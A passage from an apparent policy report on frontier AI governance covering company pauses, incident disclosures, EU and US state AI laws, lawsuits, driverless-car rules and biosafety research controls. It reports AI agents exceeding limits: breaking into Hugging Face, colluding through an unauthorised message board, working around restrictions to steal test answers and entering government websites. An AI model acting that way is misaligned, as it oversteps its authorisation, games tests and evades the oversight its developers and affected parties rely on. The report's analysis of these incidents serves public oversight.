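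OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

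Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a company should have to produce similar safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because engineers understand aircraft much better than anyone understands a new AI model. In November, OpenAI added a compulsory review before a model passes from researchers to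 other staff, and another before release. OpenAI still writes the arguments and decides whether they are good enough.

OpenAI also argues that stopping alone has serious downsides. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had told staff at a meeting about the idea of pausing in coordination with rival laboratories. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal under which all the leading companies would have to prove that their safeguards work at agreed levels of AI ability. OpenAI has not said what the first level would be or how a company would pass.

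OpenAI stopped alone twice and remained one of the leading companies, which weakens Anthropic's case a little. But one pause lasted only about two weeks and the other 11 days, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could stop for six months without falling behind.

### What the companies disclosed

METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*.

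Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal tests.

These reports are the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the airlines' records of minor faults, and both companies changed their procedures because of what they found. But the companies sometimes told the people affected very late. The Australian magazine *Information Age* reported that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. Companies also can't be compared fairly by their number of reports, because a company that watches its models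 closely will find more to disclose.

### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It contrasts the company's reputation for safety with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it gave up its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

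The first charge is the hardest to answer. Anthropic argues in its defence that somebody will build this technology and that a careful company should be among the leaders. Every company in the race can say the same about itself, and if they all believe it, none will slow down. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The list of signatories is less persuasive than it looks. It includes the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible and were unlikely to have welcomed a pause. Anthropic also did better than most of its competitors in both ratings described above, but it can be more careful than they are and still not be safe. Anthropic itself promises to disclose when its models pose a serious risk, even if other companies' models are just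 as dangerous.

Critics think Anthropic's IPO will test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some former allies in the safety movement have already turned against the company.

### Did the promises change what companies did?

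The White House scores give some signs that companies were already doing what they promised. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. They also searched for evidence from the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

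The detailed policies probably did more. Anthropic says that its own policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons questions, because staff had to treat them as a condition of launching a model, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's decision to slow down Astra is a similar case. In both cases, the company could adopt the safeguard and stay competitive. When Anthropic expected the next safeguards to make it fall behind its competitors, it changed its policy.

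A better test would record when each practice began and compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not. Nobody appears to have done this. It would be difficult because nearly all the leading American companies signed, and several governments now require some of what the companies promised.

### What outside checks add

Wang and colleagues could see only what companies chose to publish, so a secretive company with excellent security got the same zero as a careless one. METR, which had access to some of Anthropic's internal data, found that the company's report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The timing suggests that the outside review had an effect, though Anthropic may have been about to announce it anyway.

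Anthropic's policy sets sensible conditions for outside reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company, they receive a nearly complete copy of the risk report, and they can publish their disagreements. But the February version required a review only when a very powerful model's public report left out important information. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its models are safe. Williams and Freund think the company could commit to using outside reviewers more widely, which would encourage more organisations to offer reviews.

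Reviewers cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the public cannot always check the reviewers' work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying the evidence could help competitors speed up too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR can criticise a company without losing access to its data.

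## What have binding laws on AI and robots changed?

Breaking a voluntary promise can damage an AI company's reputation, but breaking a law can also lead to a fine or the withdrawal of a product. The European Union and California now have laws written for the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws have made companies give officials more information. But by early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine against a leading AI developer under any of them, and California's reporting rules didn't cover the most serious AI accident of the year. Regulators of driverless cars have done more to enforce their rules. In October 2023 California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

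### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025. Developers must document each model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

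The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would exceed that threshold in about a month.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act, and signatories can use it to show that they do. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model in the stricter group, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to prove its compliance another way.

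The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Alina Maria Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so a company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

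The EU has delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact for enforcement.

### California and New York

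California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

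The law sets no safety standard of its own. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. It argues that companies have most of the expertise and that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, so the first law should produce evidence for later ones.

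New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to the California law, and the final version does not include the prohibition. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

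| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Developers with a model over 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
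| Enforcer | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can officials withdraw a model under this law? | Yes | No | No |

California's SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, which makes a precise promise riskier for them than a vague one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking ability, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against such a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California has announced no penalty. OpenAI could settle the question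 by rewriting the sentence, which is legal if it publishes and explains the change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and that officials would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

### An attack that nobody had to report

SB 53's incident-reporting requirement had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state emergency official testified on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of the incidents triggered the law.

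Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

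The Hugging Face attack might meet the first two conditions. The agents got around their restrictions to steal test answers, though it is debatable whether that was deception, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than deceit. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and little money was lost. They also point out that officials may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident increased the risk of catastrophe, even though a report should give them that kind of information.

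They would require reports of anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, including in models the public cannot use yet. Reporting more would add paperwork, and a company might look less closely for problems it would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send routine reports periodically and anonymously, with urgent notices only for the worst cases.

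In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible but not certain, because the bill covered only incidents that increased the risk of serious harm. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version left that to the legislature, with advice from a state department.

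OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53. In the meantime, it was free to decide what investigators could see. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. Both groups also agreed not to assess whether the company had responded properly.

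### The AI Office's first questions

European officials also learned of the attack from OpenAI's public statement. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a corporate blog post". The duty to report serious incidents already existed, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is also unclear whether the attack met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires serious harm, for example to people, infrastructure or property.

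Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

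A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, so it has more reason to answer truthfully than it would if METR asked. In an open letter that month, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requests if necessary, first with evaluations and fines, and ultimately by taking models off the market. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results for itself.

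### New practices and old ones

Much of what these laws require was already common. Most of the companies that made safety promises in Seoul had published a safety policy before any of these rules applied, and many already labelled AI-made images. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have now signed a European code on labelling. OpenAI recently extended its hidden markings to audio.

| Practice | Before the laws | What the laws added | Known result by early December 2026 |
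|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Common among leading companies | In California, a penalty for breaking it | One public accusation, no known penalty |
| Reporting serious incidents to governments | Voluntary | A duty with deadlines | No published report under SB 53 |
| Telling officials about risks from internal use | Voluntary and irregular | Regular summaries to California | Confidential |
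| Answering regulators' questions | Mostly voluntary | A fine in the EU for refusing or misleading | Two rounds of requests from the Commission |
| Labelling AI-made content | Common for images and sound | A duty in the EU | Over 180 signatories to the code |

The clearest new practices are therefore private exchanges between companies and regulators, which outsiders can't easily assess. The laws may also have prompted commitments from companies that had held back from publishing safety policies. Mistral, for example, had not published one by March 2025 but has since signed the European code, which requires a safety framework for any model in the stricter group.

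There is no public sign that either the AI Act's safety rules or SB 53 has made a developer change or withhold a leading model. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026 because of its own policy, although SB 53 now requires it to follow that policy. The head of the California legislature's privacy committee said the same month that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law. The first state summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will leave out company names and trade secrets but should at least show whether there were any reports.

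### Lawsuits under older laws

Prosecutors have gone further with laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state also argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them its tests were secure and closely monitored. None of this has been proved in court.

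The investigation had already produced information that SB 53 had not. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 27 incidents it had disclosed publicly. But subpoenas are a slow way to get information, and the state served this one on 30 September, more than two months after the attack. It complains that OpenAI replied mostly with public statements and redacted messages.

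The state is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be at most $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under similar laws by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic implants. The state also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, as the Associated Press reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an order could matter more than the money, because SB 53 gives officials no similar power.

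A company can reduce its risk of a deception claim by promising less. The nuisance claim is harder to avoid because it depends on the danger to the public. But it is less certain to succeed, since courts developed nuisance law for things like polluted rivers and blocked roads.

Four non-profit groups made a broader claim a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that no AI agent attacked.

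Fifteen other states demanded more information from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Eight states sued the company in October, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of their claims resembled earlier ones against Meta, which had just settled a case about teenagers and social media.

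The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) linked the demands to growing public concern about advanced AI. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It normally negotiates an order, and the company pays if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

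Older laws can work faster when a regulator has the power to stop a product. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added an age check and a way for people to object to its training on their data. These changes concerned privacy and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### The attempt to override state laws

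American AI companies prefer one national rule to many state rules, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 remains in force.

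Congress could still override it. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, but nobody has introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' worries about AI, as Uuk notes, so a bill that removes state protections without replacing them may struggle in the new Congress in January. The draft would probably not stop California's case against OpenAI, which relies on laws that apply to any business.

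SB 53 lets California recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Companies could then report each incident only once.

### China's approval system

China is the only major AI power that routinely decides whether chatbots may reach the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Baidu had shown its chatbot Ernie to selected users that March but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after getting approval. By March 2025 the government had registered 346 services.

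The official test standard requires a company to have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model must also answer at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not refuse, including some on sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics.

These rules have changed what companies release, and they show that a government can require a test before launch without stopping an industry. But they mostly cover chatbot output, especially about politics, so a model could pass the test and still help someone make a virus. Companies can also use a model internally without registering it.

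### Safety rules for machines

Robots have had binding safety rules for much longer. Since the 1990s, manufacturers selling industrial machines in the EU have had to identify the hazards, design them out or guard against them, and keep a file that inspectors can demand. Authorities can order a dangerous machine off the market. Most manufacturers certify their own machines, usually by following published standards. A typical standard requires a robot arm to stop when somebody opens the gate to its enclosure.

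A new EU regulation will replace these rules on 20 January 2027 and takes more account of software. An independent body will have to check any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people in a robot's path. Manufacturers will also have to protect safety software from tampering and record changes to it.

The United States has no equivalent approval system, but employers must keep their workplaces safe. Larry Layne, a federal safety researcher, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, or fewer than two a year. In most cases, a robot running under its own power struck the worker. The death toll is low, but nobody knows how many more people would have died without the rules. Factories also have commercial reasons to fence off dangerous robots.

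### Crash reports for driverless cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, with a one-day deadline for the most serious ones, whoever was at fault. In about the first ten months, companies reported 130 crashes of vehicles built to drive themselves, 108 of which caused no injuries. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage.

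Crash reports help engineers find faults that affect every car in a fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move while a tow truck was pulling it at an angle. Waymo updated the software across its fleet and recalled 444 vehicles.

The counts alone don't show which company is safest, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Waymo publishes its mileage, and its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in that result, but outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports.

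### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

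| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise meets officials and reports the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging |
| 13 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives the full video |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October | Cruise stops driverless service throughout the United States |
| November | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change the software |
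| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only the first part of the video, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired later concluded that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some meetings, and that none of Cruise's staff had mentioned the dragging aloud.

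Cruise's report therefore started the process, but officials could not have finished it without the video and another agency that had seen it. The DMV could then act within 11 days because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The two main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The fines were tiny for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and the loss of permits and trust did the company far more harm.

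It is harder to say how many injuries the suspension prevented. The software change fixed a fault, but that sequence of events was very unusual.

### What AI regulators could borrow

AI regulators could copy the simple rule for reporting car crashes. A company must report that its car hit someone, without first deciding whether the crash reveals a greater danger to the public. A similar AI rule might require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

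They could also ask for the original records. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report under the state AI laws needs little more than the date and a short summary, and Cruise's omission shows that a summary can leave out important facts. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the video is a log of its commands.

California also required a permit to test driverless cars on public roads, before any passenger could ride in one. AI companies need no permit to test a model, although the July attack happened during a test. Under a permit system, somebody would have to decide when a model was safe enough to test. That is much harder than judging a car, because NHTSA and the DMV could compare Cruise with ordinary drivers, and there is no similar baseline for a new kind of AI.

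AI accidents are also easier to miss. A car crash leaves an injured person, witnesses and often a police report, so a company that hides one will probably be caught. According to the California complaint, OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Withdrawing an AI product may also not work. Cruise's cars stayed in their garages after the suspension, but once a company has published a model's weights, people can keep running their copies even if a regulator orders them to stop.

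Even for cars, counting accidents works poorly for the rarest harms. About 1.26 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.7 deaths in the 56.7 million miles that Waymo studied. If Waymo's cars were just as deadly, there would still be about a 49% chance of no deaths over that distance. AI regulators who want to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened have even less accident data to use.

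## Do strict controls slow useful research or move it elsewhere?

Controls on dangerous research can also hold back useful work. Scientists may give up a project, finish it later, move it abroad or to a private funder, or leave the field. Few studies have measured any of these effects. After the United States tightened controls on anthrax and Ebola research in 2001 and 2002, scientists published more papers, but each paper cost two to five times as much. After it limited funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, American output in that field fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, then later recovered much of the loss. There seems to be no similar estimate for the roughly 40 projects that the NIH suspended in 2025, or for the new AI laws.

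| Possible cost | Anthrax and Ebola | Stem cells | 2025 suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work not done | Total output rose | Some lasting loss, mainly outside elite universities | Not measured |
| Work delayed | Not measured | Largest shortfall from 2001 to 2003 | About 17 months by December 2026 |
| Work moved | Fewer joint papers with foreigners on some anthrax research | Bigger role for foreign partners and private money | No figures |
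| People leaving | More authors overall, but no count of departures | Anecdotes only | Predicted, not measured |

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria using a false letterhead. No law stopped him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts how the government then made laboratories register before they sent or received the most dangerous germs, but not if they only kept germs they already had. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, and the list it got was probably incomplete.

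Two laws closed this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from possessing the listed germs. They included anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries the US government considered sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required laboratories to register the listed germs they held, allow inspections and submit their workers' fingerprints for a security check. By the end of 2012 the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

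In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for effects of these laws by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, they used research on *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections, as a control. The laws did not cover *Klebsiella*, so a change that also appeared in *Klebsiella* research would probably have had some other cause.

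Dias and colleagues found no sign that the field was shrinking. After 2002 it had more papers, more authors and more newcomers. But in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman said that anthrax researchers published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only 3 afterwards.

Some of the extra money must have paid for security and paperwork, but the new laws also coincided with a large increase in government spending on defence against biological weapons. If the number of papers rose while the number per dollar fell by a factor of 5.7, funding must have grown more than 5.7 times. A field that grows so quickly will spend some of the money on buildings and training, and the papers may take years to appear. Comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the funding, because it was not a focus of either. A better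 control would be a germ that received the new money but was not subject to the new rules.

Counting papers also misses some losses. In October 2001 Iowa State University destroyed an anthrax collection it had built up over about 70 years, and nobody can say what scientists might have learned from it. The number of authors can rise even while experienced researchers leave. International work changed too, with American and foreign scientists writing more papers together on Ebola but fewer on some kinds of anthrax research.

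### Stem cells and the missing papers

The American limits on stem cell funding are easier to study, because they surprised most scientists and applied to one narrow field. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, using a method that destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants for approved lines had to set up a separate laboratory.

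Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what would have happened without this policy. They counted how many later papers each year cited the most important stem cell papers from before the policy, as listed in an NIH report. They did the same for the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was discovered at about the same time, because the policy did not affect that field. They also compared American papers with foreign ones to separate the effect of American policy from worldwide trends.

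Stem cell research can grow and still fall well short of what it would otherwise have produced. In an invented example, American scientists wrote 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference before 2001. Afterwards they wrote 124 a year on stem cells and 200 on RNA interference. If stem cell research would otherwise have grown as fast as RNA interference, the shortfall is 76 papers a year, or 38%. Furman and colleagues used essentially this method.

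The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%, mostly between 2001 and 2003. American output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities caught up almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors were less affected than purely American ones. Harvard and other leading universities raised money from private donors, while some scientists worked with partners in countries with looser rules. New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects only in December 2005, so state money cannot explain the start of the recovery.

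Overall, the restrictions seem mainly to have delayed the field. Less prestigious universities probably lost more because they had fewer rich donors and foreign contacts. Some scientists also did less work in the field. Fred Gage, a stem cell researcher in San Diego, complained about the time the restrictions took up and said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field". The citation study did not follow individual scientists, so it can't show how many made the same choice.

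The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with RNA interference, a field that grew very fast and whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 2006. If stem cell research would have grown more slowly even without the policy, the true loss was smaller. Furman and colleagues also tried other comparison groups, but citations still miss research that starts in a completely new direction. The federal government had not yet funded any research on these cells when Bush announced the policy, so the shortfall is relative to the growth scientists could have expected, not an earlier level of support.

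### The projects suspended in 2025

The May 2025 order against dangerous gain-of-function research had a more immediate effect, because it stopped projects already under way. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued that June, NIH told researchers that it would suspend any project that met the order's definition and would accept no requests for exceptions. Researchers had until the end of the month to report any such work that NIH had missed.

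The usual figure of 40 suspended projects comes from journalists, not from a list published by the NIH. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* reported the suspensions in July 2025. *Science* had obtained a letter to the White House in which Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV and tuberculosis, put the total at more than 40 awards and counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, more than the press had found. There seems to be no full public breakdown of the rest. In September 2026, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) still gave the total as 40, about half on tuberculosis, and reported that the NIH had also halted some research on antibodies.

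Tuberculosis researchers were especially likely to be affected because the order's seven forbidden outcomes include making a germ resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group found that the NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 awards for this reason. To learn how the bacteria resist a drug, a scientist may expose them to it, keep the survivors and look for the mutations they share. The experiment produces resistant bacteria, but many patients already carry similar ones.

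Scientists may also move a single gene from the tuberculosis bacterium into a harmless relative, which they can study without the strict containment that tuberculosis requires. This is safer than working with the original germ, but it can look like forbidden research because it may give the harmless relative a dangerous new ability. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, consider such experiments rational.

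A project also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", which should have excluded many routine experiments. But *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* points out that university biosafety committees had never had to apply this test. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a cautious official could argue that almost any change to the bacterium that causes it might have serious consequences.

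The NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed some. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called this assessment inappropriate and confirmed that Memoli had ordered a pause on the full list, but gave no total. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited by Treatment Action Group, Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

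The NIH said the pause was temporary and a final decision would follow under the new policy. Pausing every doubtful project for a few weeks would have been a reasonable precaution, but by December 2026 the suspensions had lasted about 17 months. If all 40 projects were still on hold, the delays added up to about 57 years of planned research time.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of these projects have found other money, moved abroad or lost their staff. ASM (2025) wrote to the NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations that the agency had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and warned that the suspensions could drive people out of the field. That prediction is plausible, since a laboratory can't keep paying its staff indefinitely without a grant. A later study could test it by comparing the suspended projects with any of the other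 172 that continued, to see which researchers were still publishing on the same germs five years later.

### Costs of AI regulation

No comparable study of the European AI Act or California's SB 53 appears to exist. Both laws are new, and they cover nearly all the leading developers, so it is hard to find similar, unaffected companies for comparison. Many of the developers also did much of what the laws require before they had to.

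The best-known figures are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, predicted that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center relied on a study for the European Commission, which estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. Some of the researchers who wrote that study objected that the 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. If high-risk systems made up 10% of AI spending, a 17% increase in their cost would raise the total by only 1.7%. Nobody can check either forecast yet, because the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

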